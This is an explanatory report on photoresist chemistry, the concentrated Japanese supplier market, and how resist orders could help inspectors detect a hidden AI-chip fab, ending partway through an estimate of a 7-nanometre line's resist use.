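# Photoresist Supply as a Sign of Undeclared Advanced Chip Production

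## What photoresist does and why it might reveal a chip factory

Photoresist, or resist for short, is a light-sensitive liquid that chipmakers use to print circuit patterns on wafers, the thin silicon discs that they cut into chips. A chip factory, or fab, spreads the liquid into a film, shines a pattern of light on it and washes away either the parts the light reached or the parts it missed. The remaining film shields the material underneath while other machines work on the bare areas, and then the fab removes it. Fabs have to keep buying photoresist because they use more of it for nearly every layer of a chip. A few firms, most of them Japanese, make nearly all of the grades needed for advanced chips.

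This dependence might be useful in arms control. If governments agreed to limit the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), one of them could try to make such chips in a secret fab, and its photoresist purchases might reveal the fab. How good a clue they would be depends partly on trade and politics, but first on what photoresist does in the factory and how closely its chemistry has to fit the machines.

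### One lithography step

Lithography prints a pattern with light. *Intro to Photolithography*, a training course from the American memory-chip maker Micron, follows a wafer through one round of the process. The wafer starts in the track, a machine that handles the liquids and the heating. A vapour drives water off the surface so that the photoresist will stick, and many layers also get an undercoat that keeps light from reflecting. A nozzle then drops several millilitres of resist on the wafer, which spins at thousands of revolutions a minute until the liquid spreads into an even film. A hot plate then heats the wafer at roughly 100 to 200 °C for a few minutes to evaporate the solvent and harden the remaining resist.

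A scanner then exposes the resist to ultraviolet light through a patterned plate called a mask, and a lens shrinks the image to a quarter of its size. Each exposure covers a small patch of the wafer, so the scanner may repeat it more than a hundred times. The wafer then returns to the track for a second bake, which completes the chemical change that the light began. Finally, the track develops the wafer, usually with an alkaline solution that dissolves the exposed resist.

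The fab then measures the pattern and, if it is bad, strips the resist and starts over with a fresh coat. Otherwise, the wafer goes on to etching, which removes the material the resist leaves bare, or to implantation, which changes how well the bare silicon conducts. Finally, the fab strips the remaining resist.

A memory wafer goes through this loop dozens of times. Leading-edge chips have more than 70 lithography layers, according to *PFAS-Containing Photo-Acid Generators Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) by the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium, a group of chipmakers and their suppliers. Each layer needs a new coat of photoresist, most of which is wasted. Murashige notes in *Trends in High-End Photoresists* (2023), a study for the Japanese bank Mizuho, that fabs apply more liquid than the film needs. The films in Micron's example are 100 to 250 nanometres thick, or about 0.01 to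 0.02 millilitres of solid material on a 300-millimetre wafer. The rest of the several millilitres applied evaporates or flies off the edge.

### How a resist turns light into a pattern

The oldest resists still in use are about 70 percent solvent, 20 percent resin and 10 percent sensitizer, according to the reference site *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*. The sensitizer turns acidic in light, which lets the alkaline developer dissolve the film. Light has to convert each sensitizer molecule individually. The lamps in older machines were bright enough for this, but when the industry moved to a wavelength of 248 nanometres to make finer patterns, the first light sources were too dim.

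C. Grant Willson and Hiroshi Ito at IBM and Jean Fréchet, then at the University of Ottawa, developed chemical amplification to get round this problem. A chemically amplified resist has four main ingredients. A polymer resin forms the film and carries side groups that acid can cut off. A photoacid generator releases a strong acid when light breaks it up. A quencher limits how far the acid spreads, and a solvent keeps the mixture liquid until the first bake.

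Exposure does little more than release acid from the generator. The main change comes in the second bake, when heat lets an acid molecule cut a side group off the resin, making that stretch of resin soluble in the developer. The reaction regenerates the acid, which moves on to the next group. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium says this cycle can repeat hundreds or even several thousand times, so the resist needs fewer photons and the scanner can move faster. The University of Texas at Austin's *Photolithography Process Flow* gives this speed as a main attraction of the method. However, acid that travels too far blurs the pattern by making resist soluble where the mask had kept it dark. The quencher and the temperature and length of the bake therefore all help to decide how fine a line the resist can hold.

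Each wavelength needs its own chemistry, mainly because light has to reach the bottom of the film. The older resins absorb too much light at 248 nanometres, so chemists replaced them with polyhydroxystyrene, which absorbs too much at 193 nanometres. Only the strongest acids are active in the transparent resins that replaced it. Camphorsulfonic acid, which had worked well at 248 nanometres, was useless in them, so resists for 193 nanometres came to rely on extremely strong fluorinated acids.

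An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) photon, at 13.5 nanometres, carries about fourteen times the energy of a photon at 193 nanometres. The same dose of energy therefore contains far fewer photons, and chance variation in where they land leaves rough edges and missing features. Each photon also knocks electrons loose in the resist, and these electrons drive much of the chemistry, which is hard to predict. In *More is not always better*, Holzmeier, van Setten and colleagues (2026) studied a fluorine-rich acid generator that should have made a resist more sensitive, because fluorine absorbs EUV light strongly. Under EUV light, the molecule mostly broke apart. Intact molecules made up only 3 percent of the ions detected, and none of the main break-up routes led to the acid that the resist needs. Chemically amplified resists are still the most common kind for EUV, though metal-oxide and dry-deposited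 resists compete with them for future chips.

Chipmakers that use the same wavelength don't all use the same resist formula. Modern resists often blend three or four photoacid generators, and changing one of them takes nearly as much work as developing the original resist. *Integrated Report 2024* (2025), from the Japanese supplier Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), describes resists as custom products that the company tunes to each customer's manufacturing process.

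### The classes of resist

The trade sorts resists by the light they respond to. Wavelength matters because of Rayleigh's equation, which gives the finest pattern a scanner can print:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

R is the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures the range of angles over which the lens collects light. k₁ covers everything else in the process, including resist quality, and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. Immersion scanners fill the gap between lens and wafer with water, which raises NA from 0.93 to 1.35 and allows the same 193-nanometre light to print finer lines.

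The half-pitches below are Micron's. A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and its name, such as 7 nanometres, no longer matches any one dimension on the chip. The nodes below are approximate and refer to the finest layers each class prints.

| Resist class | Wavelength | Smallest half-pitch, one exposure | Typical nodes | Typical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line (mercury lamp) | 436 and 365 nm | 280–350 nm (i-line) | 350 nm and older | Power chips, older logic; coarse layers of newer chips |
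| KrF (krypton fluoride laser) | 248 nm | 80–110 nm | 250–130 nm | Older logic, 3D flash memory; coarser layers of advanced chips |
| ArF dry (argon fluoride laser) | 193 nm | 57–65 nm | 90–65 nm | Older processors and memory; middle layers of advanced chips |
| ArF immersion | 193 nm, through water | 38 nm | 45–7 nm | Processors and memory, including 7 nm chips made without EUV |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 13 nm | 7 nm and below | Latest AI processors, phone processors and memory |

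When a new class of photoresist is introduced, chipmakers use it for the finest layers and continue to use older classes for the others. TOK's *Corporate Profile 2025* (2025) dates the company's KrF resist to 1997, its ArF resist to 2001 and its EUV resist to 2018, and TOK still sells all three. According to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, KrF resist is used to print the larger features of advanced logic and memory chips, as well as to make mature chips. TOK's list of materials for an AI processor and its stacked memory includes resists ranging from i-line to EUV.

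### Seven nanometres without EUV

A fab without EUV machines can still make patterns finer than its scanners can resolve. On the 7-nanometre node of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, the tightest metal lines repeat every 40 nanometres, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* (early 2023). That is a half-pitch of 20 nanometres, but an immersion scanner can resolve no finer than 38. Printing these lines in a single exposure would require a k₁ of 0.14 in Rayleigh's equation, far below the physical limit.

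Multiple patterning builds one fine layer out of coarser ones. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, applies a fresh coat of resist and prints the lines in between. The self-aligned version needs only one exposure to set the spacing. The fab prints coarse lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each and removes the original line, which leaves two narrow lines. A second round turns two into four, so the fab can reach a final pitch of 40 nanometres with a scanner that prints a pitch of 160. This raises k₁ to 0.56, which is easy to achieve.

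TSMC and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC both reached 7 nanometres with immersion scanners and self-aligned quadruple patterning. By the same arithmetic, SemiAnalysis estimated that immersion scanners could achieve the line spacing of TSMC's 5-nanometre node, and that dry ArF scanners could achieve that of its 7-nanometre node, at a higher cost. Successive layers must also line up to within a few nanometres, which older scanners do less well. Still, anyone monitoring only ArF immersion resist could miss a hidden fab whose owner was willing to pay for a clumsier dry ArF process.

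The choice of method also changes how much resist a fab consumes. If the fab prints lines in several exposures, each exposure needs a new coat. Self-aligned quadruple patterning fixes the position of all four lines with one exposure, and its additional coats come from later exposures that cut the long parallel lines into separate wires. SemiAnalysis therefore overstates it when it describes the method as four lithography layers that the fab must align. Multiple patterning does add coats of resist, but not necessarily four for every fine layer.

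### What a hidden fab cannot avoid buying

An agreement that limits AI chips depends on counting them, which fails if a party can make chips in secret. The secret fab might be a separate plant or a production line inside a known one. Sales records for lithography machines are of limited use in finding it, because a state may already own the machines. SemiAnalysis counted more than a hundred deep-ultraviolet scanners (KrF and ArF) at SMIC alone by early 2023, and Western governments did not know which nodes they were used for.

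Inspectors would therefore look for inputs that a hidden fab cannot avoid buying for as long as it runs. They need a signature, an observable trace that is likely if the hidden activity exists and unlikely if it does not. Bayes' rule gives the strength of such a trace as a ratio:

odds of a hidden fab after seeing the trace = odds before × (chance of the trace with a hidden fab ÷ chance of the trace without one)

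Suppose an unexplained order for resist would turn up 90% of the time if there were a hidden fab and 30% of the time if there were none. Seeing the order would then triple the odds that a hidden fab exists. If the order were equally likely in both cases, it would provide no evidence. Four tests help judge how useful a given input is as evidence.

Photoresist can reveal a chip factory only if the factory needs it. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium says most of today's chips would be impossible to make without chemically amplified resists. The consortium had a motive to stress this, since it was arguing against limits on the fluorinated chemicals (PFAS) in those resists, but the lithography step supports its claim, because a fab that prints with light needs a material that reacts to light. However, a fab could use resist stockpiled before the agreement instead of buying it while inspectors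 are watching, which would weaken the signature.

A useful sign should also be specific to advanced chips, and the classes of photoresist differ in how specific they are. KrF resist goes into so many ordinary products that an order for it is very weak evidence of advanced production. EUV resist is much stronger evidence. ArF immersion resist, the class that matters most for a fab without EUV machines, lies between them because chips at 28 or 45 nanometres need it too. The exact formula might reveal more than the class does. Suppliers often adjust a resist to the customer's node and feature size, so a product code could in principle distinguish a 7-nanometre line from a 28-nanometre one, if the supplier shares what it knows.

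Photoresist can reveal a hidden fab only if outsiders can track its shipments. Because there are so few suppliers, there are few order books to check, and shipments across a border also pass through customs. American export licences add little to this record, because the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists materials among the parts of the chip supply chain that remain open to China. Delivery records also don't show what happens to photoresist after it reaches the customer. A declared fab could order more than it needs and pass the surplus to a hidden one. To detect this, an inspector would have to compare the declared fab's purchases with its output.

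Finally, the input must be hard to replace from domestic sources, or a state could supply its hidden fab without leaving any foreign record. The consortium's figures suggest that replacement would be slow. Its experts expect a supplier to need one to more than five years to develop a single PFAS-free substitute. The fab must then test the resist before using it in production, a process called qualification. This takes another 7 to 17 months if all goes well, can run past two years, and costs $350,000 to $1.6 million per resist. These estimates are for a commercial fab that must avoid losing wafers and a supplier that must invent new chemistry. A domestic firm copying a known type of resist has less to invent, and a government that wants AI chips badly enough could shorten the trials and scrap more wafers.

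## The Japanese firms that supply most advanced photoresist

An inspector looking for a hidden fab's photoresist orders would begin with five Japanese companies: JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), Shin-Etsu Chemical, Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical. According to Murashige, the American company Kodak developed photoresists in the 1950s, and TOK began work on its own in 1962, followed by the other four. The five now sell most of the world's advanced resist, but published estimates of their share disagree, which affects how many companies an inspector would have to ask.

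### The suppliers and their plants

Three companies outside Japan also matter. Qnity Electronics is the electronics business that the American chemical company DuPont spun off in November 2025. Merck KGaA is a German chemical and drug company, and Dongjin Semichem is a South Korean maker of electronic materials.

| Company | Resist classes | Main resist plants | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSR | i-line to EUV | Yokkaichi (Japan), Belgium, California | Japan Investment Corporation, a state-backed fund |
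| TOK | g-line to EUV | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, United States | Public shareholders |
| Shin-Etsu Chemical | Mainly KrF, ArF and EUV | Naoetsu and Fukui (Japan), Taiwan | Public shareholders |
| Fujifilm | i-line to EUV | Mainly Shizuoka (Japan) | Public shareholders |
| Sumitomo Chemical | i-line to EUV | Osaka (Japan), South Korea | Public shareholders |
| Qnity | i-line to ArF, some EUV | United States, Japan, South Korea | Public shareholders |
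| Merck KGaA | Mainly older classes | Germany and Asia | Founding family and public shareholders |
| Dongjin Semichem | i-line to ArF, EUV in development | South Korea | Public shareholders |

Photoresist is a sideline for most of these companies. Shin-Etsu is better known for silicon wafers and PVC, and Sumitomo Chemical for petrochemicals and pesticides. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) is much more specialised. According to its annual report to investors, *統合レポート 2026* (2026), TOK had 2,132 employees and sales of ¥237 billion in 2025, nearly all from photoresists, other electronic materials and related high-purity chemicals.

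Several suppliers have built plants close to their customers. TOK has sites in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany that combine development, production and sales, and it is expanding at Koriyama and Aso in Japan and at Incheon and Pyeongtaek in South Korea. A Japanese company's resist can therefore reach a fab without being shipped from Japan. In 2019, for example, South Korean chipmakers reportedly turned to Belgium for EUV resist. An inspector would not find such deliveries in Japan's customs records but could find them in a supplier's sales ledger that covers all its subsidiaries.

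### The state-backed purchase of JSR

JSR began as a maker of synthetic rubber and became one of the two or three largest photoresist suppliers. In June 2023 it agreed to a takeover by Japan Investment Corporation (JIC), a fund backed by the Japanese government.

Murashige attributes the deal to chipmakers' growing bargaining power over their suppliers, because only a few chipmakers can still afford to develop the newest processes. Foreign materials companies had responded by merging. Merck bought Versum Materials in 2019, and the American company Entegris announced its purchase of CMC Materials in 2021. Japan's suppliers had stayed small and profitable, but their research and plant costs were rising. JIC wanted JSR to lead a consolidation of the industry and to invest for the long term without having to satisfy stock market investors.

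JIC's purchase of JSR took a year. JIC planned to open its offer to shareholders in late December 2023, but JSR (2024) reported that the review under Chinese competition law was still unfinished by then. The offer ran from 19 March to 16 April 2024, and JIC bought more than 84% of the shares, according to Chiang and Hsiao (2024) at the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes. The company then merged every 88 million shares into one, which JSR (2024) said would leave JIC's bidding company as the only shareholder. The stock left the Tokyo exchange on 25 June.

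JSR soon made a first acquisition, Yamanaka Hutech, which supplies high-purity chemicals for depositing thin films on wafers. JSR (2024) described it as a step in a strategy that anticipates industry reorganisation. A merger with another large photoresist maker would be harder. Murashige expected Japan's competition authority to object because JSR's share was already so large, and he also warned that rivalry had kept the Japanese firms inventive.

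The buyout gives the Japanese government influence over the owner of one major supplier. That should make cooperation with a verification scheme easier to arrange, although ownership alone doesn't release the supplier from its duty of confidentiality to customers. The other four companies answer to ordinary shareholders. The delay also showed that China has some influence over who owns the suppliers, because companies that sell there may need its approval to merge.

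### How much of the market they hold

TOK publishes its share of world shipments for each class of resist. The 2024 figures come from its English report and the 2025 figures from its Japanese report.

| Resist class | TOK's share, 2024 | TOK's share, 2025 | TOK's world rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 28.0% | 29.3% | 2nd in 2024, 1st in 2025 |
| ArF | 15.9% | 14.4% | 4th in both years |
| KrF | 32.4% | 33.3% | 1st in both years |
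| g-line and i-line | 22.7% | 25.3% | 1st in both years |
| All classes | 24.7% | 26.1% | 1st in both years |

These shares measure volume, and the 2024 shares are based on estimated shipments. TOK takes them from Fuji Chimera Research Institute, a Japanese market-research firm, so they are less independent than a company filing might suggest. Still, TOK knows its own shipments and is accountable to investors for what it publishes, whereas most other available figures come from press reports and companies that sell market studies.

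#### ArF resist

ArF resist matters most for a hidden fab without EUV machines, but the data on it are poor. TOK's figure combines immersion and dry resist. Still, if TOK was fourth in 2025 with 14.4% of the market, each of the three companies above it had at least that share, so the top four together had at least 57.6% and everyone else had at most 42.4%.

According to a more precise figure of unclear origin, four firms supply 72.5% of ArF resist. This fits TOK's data, because the three leaders would then average about 19% each. At least two more companies would have to supply the remaining 27.5%, since no company below fourth place can have more than 14.4%. An inspector who wanted complete records of ArF sales would therefore need at least six companies to cooperate, and the last of them might not be Japanese.

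TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) cites a much higher figure from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which is that Shin-Etsu and TOK alone control about 80% of the world market. This contradicts TOK's filing. If the figure refers to ArF resist, Shin-Etsu alone would need more than 65%. If it refers to all resist, the two companies can have at most 52.2% together, because TOK is the largest seller with 26.1%.

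#### EUV resist

TOK, JSR and Shin-Etsu together held at most 87.9% of the EUV resist market by volume in 2025, since the largest seller had 29.3%, according to TOK's filing. The most common claim is that the three hold about 90%, which the South Korean news site Digital Today attributes to QYResearch, a company that sells market studies. That is slightly too high as a share of volume, but it could be a rounded number or a share of revenue.

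Digital Today, citing the news outlet VisionTimes, reports that the same three companies have a share of more than 95%, but TOK's data rule this out by volume. TrendForce, citing Commercial Times, puts Japan's total share at 95%. This is possible, since Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical could supply the difference, but a secondhand newspaper figure is weak evidence. In an older analysis, SemiAnalysis gives no percentage for EUV but says that JSR and TOK shipped the overwhelming majority of the chemically amplified kind.

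The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is a standard measure of how concentrated a market is. It adds up the squares of all the sellers' percentage shares, so it runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. TOK's share sets an upper limit for EUV resist. The most concentrated market it allows has three sellers with 29.3% each and a fourth with the remaining 12.1%:

HHI = 29.3² + 29.3² + 29.3² + 12.1² ≈ 2,722

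A market of 3.7 equal firms would have the same index. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. EUV resist exceeds that threshold as long as the next two largest suppliers after TOK have about 22% each, which every published estimate implies. The market has a handful of significant competitors, and no single company controls it.

#### Which company is largest

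Sources disagree on which firm is the largest supplier. Chiang and Hsiao, citing the Japanese brokerage Nomura Securities, say JSR is the world's largest photoresist maker, with a 27% share, whereas TOK claims it ranked first in 2024 with 24.7%. Both can be right only if the figures measure different things, such as revenue and volume, or cover different periods.

Global Market Insights' *Advanced Lithography Photoresist Chemicals Market*, another commercial study, puts JSR's market share at just over 18% in 2025 and the top five suppliers' combined share at 66%. It values the market at US$6.1 billion, including resists for displays. TOK uses data from SEMI, the chip industry association, which put the semiconductor photoresist market at US$3.08 billion that year. Much of the disagreement over shares may therefore come from what each study counts as photoresist.

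SemiAnalysis estimates Japan's share of all photoresist at about 75%, and Commercial Times puts it at over 70%. These estimates are closer together than those for ArF and EUV photoresist. Japan's lead is therefore well supported, but the exact ArF and EUV percentages are much less reliable.

### Why so few companies make it

The Japanese firms have kept their lead through several changes in lithography wavelength, although high profits in a growing market would normally attract newcomers. Sales of semiconductor photoresist grew by 12.7% in 2025. The investment bank UBS, in *Japanese companies are likely to continue dominating the photoresist market*, expected the firms to keep a technical advantage until at least 2030, partly because competitors elsewhere had invested little.

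#### Development with the customer

A supplier needs a chipmaker's fab to finish developing an advanced resist. The supplier sends a sample, the fab prints test patterns and reports the defects, and the supplier adjusts the formula. They repeat this many times because a change that improves one property usually harms another. For example, a more sensitive resist tends to leave rougher lines. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo has installed trial production lines that match its customers' conditions to speed up this process.

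The fab wants the adjustments partly for economic reasons. According to Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Message From CEO*, whether a chipmaker chooses the company's EUV resist depends on its sensitivity and on a low number of defects. Higher sensitivity lets a very expensive scanner expose more wafers.

This process favours existing suppliers. TOK's head of sales argues that customers give the market leader more feedback, and that its current product becomes the baseline for the next generation. He has an interest in saying so, but Murashige also found that chipmakers are reluctant to switch from a type of resist they know. Any replacement also has to go through qualification.

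Few suppliers can do all the testing themselves. An EUV scanner costs tens of billions of yen, more than the ¥15.6 billion that TOK spent on research in 2025. Murashige wrote in 2023 that Japanese suppliers had to send their newest resists by air to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or the Belgian research centre imec for testing. A newcomer without a chipmaker willing to help or a place at such a centre would have no good way to test an EUV resist. This barrier is lower for ArF resist because many more fabs own ArF scanners.

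#### Purity

A speck of metal or a stray polymer can ruin a feature a few nanometres wide. TOK reports that impurities in its most advanced products are below one part per trillion, or one gram in a million tonnes. Its limit was one part per million in the 1970s and 100 parts per trillion in the 2000s. To reach this purity, a company needs clean equipment, clean ingredients, and instruments that can detect so little contamination.

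It then has to do the same for every batch. Murashige says it is very difficult to keep a modern resist within its statistical limits over time, because the ingredients don't mix perfectly evenly. TOK's managers see their consistency as their main advantage over Chinese rivals, whose technology they acknowledge is improving. A competitor might copy a formula from a good sample and still fail to produce it consistently.

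#### A small market with high costs

Chipmakers sold about US$796 billion of semiconductors in 2025, about 260 times total spending on semiconductor photoresist. For a large chemical company, the possible reward from making photoresist is small compared with the research required. TOK continues some projects for more than ten years before they pay off, and plans to spend ¥76 billion on plants and equipment from 2025 to 2027.

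Japan's economy ministry offered subsidies for semiconductor materials, but in principle only for investments of at least ¥30 billion. Murashige suspected that some photoresist makers had not applied because their projects were too small.

High costs and a small market deter companies that need a profit, but a state that wants a secure supply can fund a producer that loses money. Funding would help less with achieving purity and getting years of feedback from leading fabs, although a state that also controls a chipmaker can order it to test local photoresist.

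#### A few makers of ingredients

Resist makers buy many of their ingredients from specialist companies, including resins, monomers (the small molecules that link up to form resins) and photoacid generators. Several of the main suppliers are Japanese, including Toyo Gosei (photoacid generators), Osaka Organic Chemical (monomers for ArF resist) and Maruzen Petrochemical (resins). Mitsubishi Chemical also sells a photoresist raw material called Lithomax.

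Ingredient makers face the same barriers on a smaller scale. Murashige explains that, to prevent contamination, they need a separate reaction vessel for each monomer or polymer in the newest resists. Customers also want smaller quantities, more varieties and tighter limits, so each vessel earns less. Resist makers and ingredient makers have long handled these risks by working together, and TOK develops new materials with its suppliers from the choice of composition onwards. A new resist company would need access to the same suppliers or have to reproduce their chemistry as well.

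Japan doesn't control the whole photoresist supply chain. Fluorine-based materials are made from the mineral fluorite, which Japanese industry buys largely from China for reasons of cost and quality. Mexico and South Africa also have large reserves, so Japan could change suppliers in time. Until it does, China could respond to a cut in photoresist deliveries by withholding fluorite.

### What one bad batch cost TSMC

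An accident at TSMC in 2019 shows why chipmakers are cautious about their suppliers. On 19 January a problem appeared at Fab 14B, a TSMC plant in Taiwan. The company traced it to one batch of photoresist from a chemical supplier it didn't name. A component of the photoresist had been treated abnormally, which created a foreign polymer in the liquid. The polymer damaged wafers for 12- and 16-nanometre chips, and TSMC discovered this only later, when fewer chips than normal worked.

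TSMC also took weeks to establish the extent of the damage. On 29 January it still expected no change in its revenue forecast (凌, 2019, reporting for the Taiwanese news site cnyes). On 15 February TSMC (2019) announced that it would scrap more wafers than it had first estimated and that the incident would cut revenue for the quarter by about US$550 million. It published no final wafer count. bit-tech's *TSMC warns of £426m hit from Fab 14B yield issue* (2019) gives an early estimate of 10,000 affected wafers, while TechPowerUp's *TSMC Revises Financial Outlook, Accounts for January Chemical Contamination and Lost Silicon* (2019) gives a range of 10,000 to 30,000.

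TSMC expected to recover most of the US$550 million in lost revenue by delivering replacement chips in the next quarter. TSMC (2019) put the lasting loss at about 3.5% of first-quarter revenue, or roughly US$250 million. Even so, the original US$550 million is more than a sixth of global spending on semiconductor photoresist in 2025. No discount on the resist could make up for a risk of that size, so a commercial fab has little reason to try a cheaper, unproven supplier.

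The incident is weaker evidence about a secret fab, because a government may tolerate scrapped wafers and a small production line would process fewer wafers before anyone noticed the fault. The fab would still lose scarce machine time and the months of work that go into each wafer. The government would probably prefer a proven Japanese resist if it could get one without attracting attention, and would otherwise use a domestic one.

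### What the suppliers know about their customers

Because few companies supply advanced photoresist, an inspector has a short list to question. Four or five companies could account for nearly all EUV resist. The list for ArF resist is longer, with at least six companies, but an agreement could still name each one. If even one supplier didn't report, much of the benefit could be lost, because a state hiding a fab would order from that supplier.

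Each supplier also knows far more about its sales than a customs officer, who may see only a chemical category, a weight and an importer on a form. The supplier knows which formula it sold, which fab it developed the formula for and often which layers the fab prints with it. It also knows how much each customer normally orders, because it has to plan production and expand plants years ahead. Its engineers visit the customer and discuss defects with the people running the line. If a fab that had declared only 28-nanometre production asked for help with patterns for a 7-nanometre process, the engineers would probably understand what the help was for.

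A careful state could avoid that conversation if it already had a declared 7-nanometre fab. It could set up the hidden line with the same machines and the same resist, which would need little new development. The supplier would then see only an existing customer ordering more of the same resist.

Suppliers also have reasons to keep quiet. TOK made 20.5% of its sales in China in 2025. Chipmakers that share their process problems with a supplier also expect it to keep those problems confidential. A supplier that volunteered such information could lose the customer to a rival, so suppliers would be more willing to report if all of them had to do so at once.

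Order records from the companies that make photoresist ingredients are a second source of evidence. If a state avoided foreign resist by having a domestic company mix its own, that company might still buy monomers or photoacid generators from Japan. Such an order would provide less information about the fab than an order for finished resist, since the same ingredient can go into several products, but it could reveal a resist maker whose output had no declared customer.

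## How much photoresist a hidden 7-nanometre production line would use

A supplier's order book could reveal a hidden fab only if the fab's orders were large or unusual enough to notice. SMIC is the best guide to their size because it already makes 7-nanometre chips in China with immersion scanners, the machines a hidden Chinese fab would most likely use.

### SMIC's production without EUV

The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and SMIC has worked around the ban with multiple patterning. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. TechInsights, which takes electronics apart to study the chips, later found a processor made with SMIC's second-generation 7-nanometre process in a Huawei phone. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm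 Card* notes that working without EUV is slower and probably yields fewer good chips.

SMIC also uses the process for AI chips. By October 2024 it had run tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's Ascend AI processor, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). A newer version, N+3, packs transistors more densely. SMIC uses it to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, but a teardown showed that the chip is still well behind foreign rivals in efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

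SMIC has little capacity to spare. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), and fifteen Chinese companies want its limited 7-nanometre capacity for their AI chips (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). A column on the Chinese business site TMTPost, *华为43%，寒武11%*, gives Huawei 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and the AI chip designer Cambricon 11%. A government that wanted more AI chips than it declared would therefore probably have to add a production line, because customers would notice if many of their wafers went missing.

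A hidden line might not need its own site. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an automatic overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The United States restricts exports to one fab, which makes AI chips, while the other can import more equipment because it officially makes only older chips. Patel and colleagues infer that the two fabs share tools but don't show it directly. Still, the layout would let a hidden line take photoresist from a declared neighbour without extra truck deliveries to the site.

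### China's own immersion scanners

Most of China's immersion scanners come from the Dutch company ASML, whose engineers also maintain them. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an industry expert who says the machines need this maintenance about every six months. A hidden fab with ASML scanners would have to let the engineers in or manage without them, a problem it would avoid by using Chinese scanners.

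In July 2026 Reuters reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, had begun mass-producing immersion scanners (The Standard, 2026). Reuters relied on one unnamed source for the company's identity. It also cited a report by the news site The Information that the maker planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT. By the end of July Aishengna had delivered the first five and fabs were testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

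Five machines is a modest start to mass production. It is less than 4% of the immersion scanners that ASML expects to ship in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The article also cites a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, that China will have a commercially viable scanner for 7-nanometre chips between 2032 and 2038, most likely around 2035. A secret fab doesn't have to be commercially viable, though, so a government might use a slow or unreliable machine earlier.

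If the fab used domestic scanners, equipment sales and maintenance visits would be weaker evidence, but it would still need photoresist. It might need more, since a scanner that aligns layers less accurately prints more bad patterns that have to be stripped and reprinted. In 2026 most of the resist would have to come from abroad, because Chinese firms supplied less than 1% of ArF immersion resist, according to Tom's Hardware.

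### The formula and its inputs

Four numbers determine how much ArF immersion resist a production line uses:

V = W × L × v × (1 + r)

V is the volume the line uses in a month. W is the number of wafers it starts that month, L is the number of immersion resist coats each wafer receives, and v is the volume the track dispenses for each coat. r is the extra share used for rework and testing. The formula leaves out other classes of resist.

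A line that starts 10,000 wafers a month, coats each one 40 times and dispenses 1.5 millilitres per coat uses 600 litres of photoresist a month if r is zero. That is about 160 one-gallon bottles a month, or 7,200 litres a year. The inputs are round numbers for a central case, and the evidence for each allows a wide range.

#### Coats per wafer

A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute, but most of them don't need the finest printing. Without EUV, the fab has to expose about a dozen critical layers two or four times each. Those layers need about 24 coats of photoresist if each is exposed twice, or about 48 if each is exposed four times.

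Two other counts suggest that this range is about right. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison in which a 7-nanometre process without EUV needs roughly 19 multiple-patterning masks up to the second layer of metal wiring, so the whole chip needs more. An analysis on the industry forum SemiWiki of the gaps between wires in SMIC's chips concludes that the first metal layer takes one exposure to set the lines and three more to cut them. The next two layers appear to take three or four exposures each.

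The low case below uses 24 coats. The high case uses 60, to allow for another dozen layers that the fab prints with a single immersion exposure each.

#### Volume per coat

Tracks typically dispense 1 to 4 millilitres of liquid onto a 300-millimetre wafer, according to *Advanced Processes for 193-nm Immersion Lithography* (Wei and Brainard, 2009). The book's example for a 193-nanometre resist uses about 3 millilitres. Most of this is excess that keeps the liquid from drying before it reaches the edge of the wafer.

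A fab can use much less resist if it tries. Li, Lehmann and Greene (2005), in *Evaluation of photo resist coating performance of small dispense nozzle size*, tested six narrow nozzles, from 0.5 to 1 millimetre across, with resists of different viscosities. For the runnier resists, 0.4 to 0.5 millilitres was enough for an acceptable film. Most 193-nanometre resists are well within that group, with a viscosity a little under twice that of water (Wei and Brainard). Wetting the wafer with solvent first can also reduce the volume needed, in one case from 3 millilitres to 1 for a protective topcoat.

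The low case therefore uses 0.5 millilitres and the high case 3 millilitres. Resist is expensive, so a commercial fab has good reason to save it, and a hidden fab has even more reason because smaller orders attract less attention.

#### Rework and testing

The value of r is mostly guesswork. It depends on how often the fab has to redo a pattern, how many test wafers it runs and how much resist it flushes through its pipes. The central case leaves out these three factors, so it is slightly too low, while the high case adds 25% for them.

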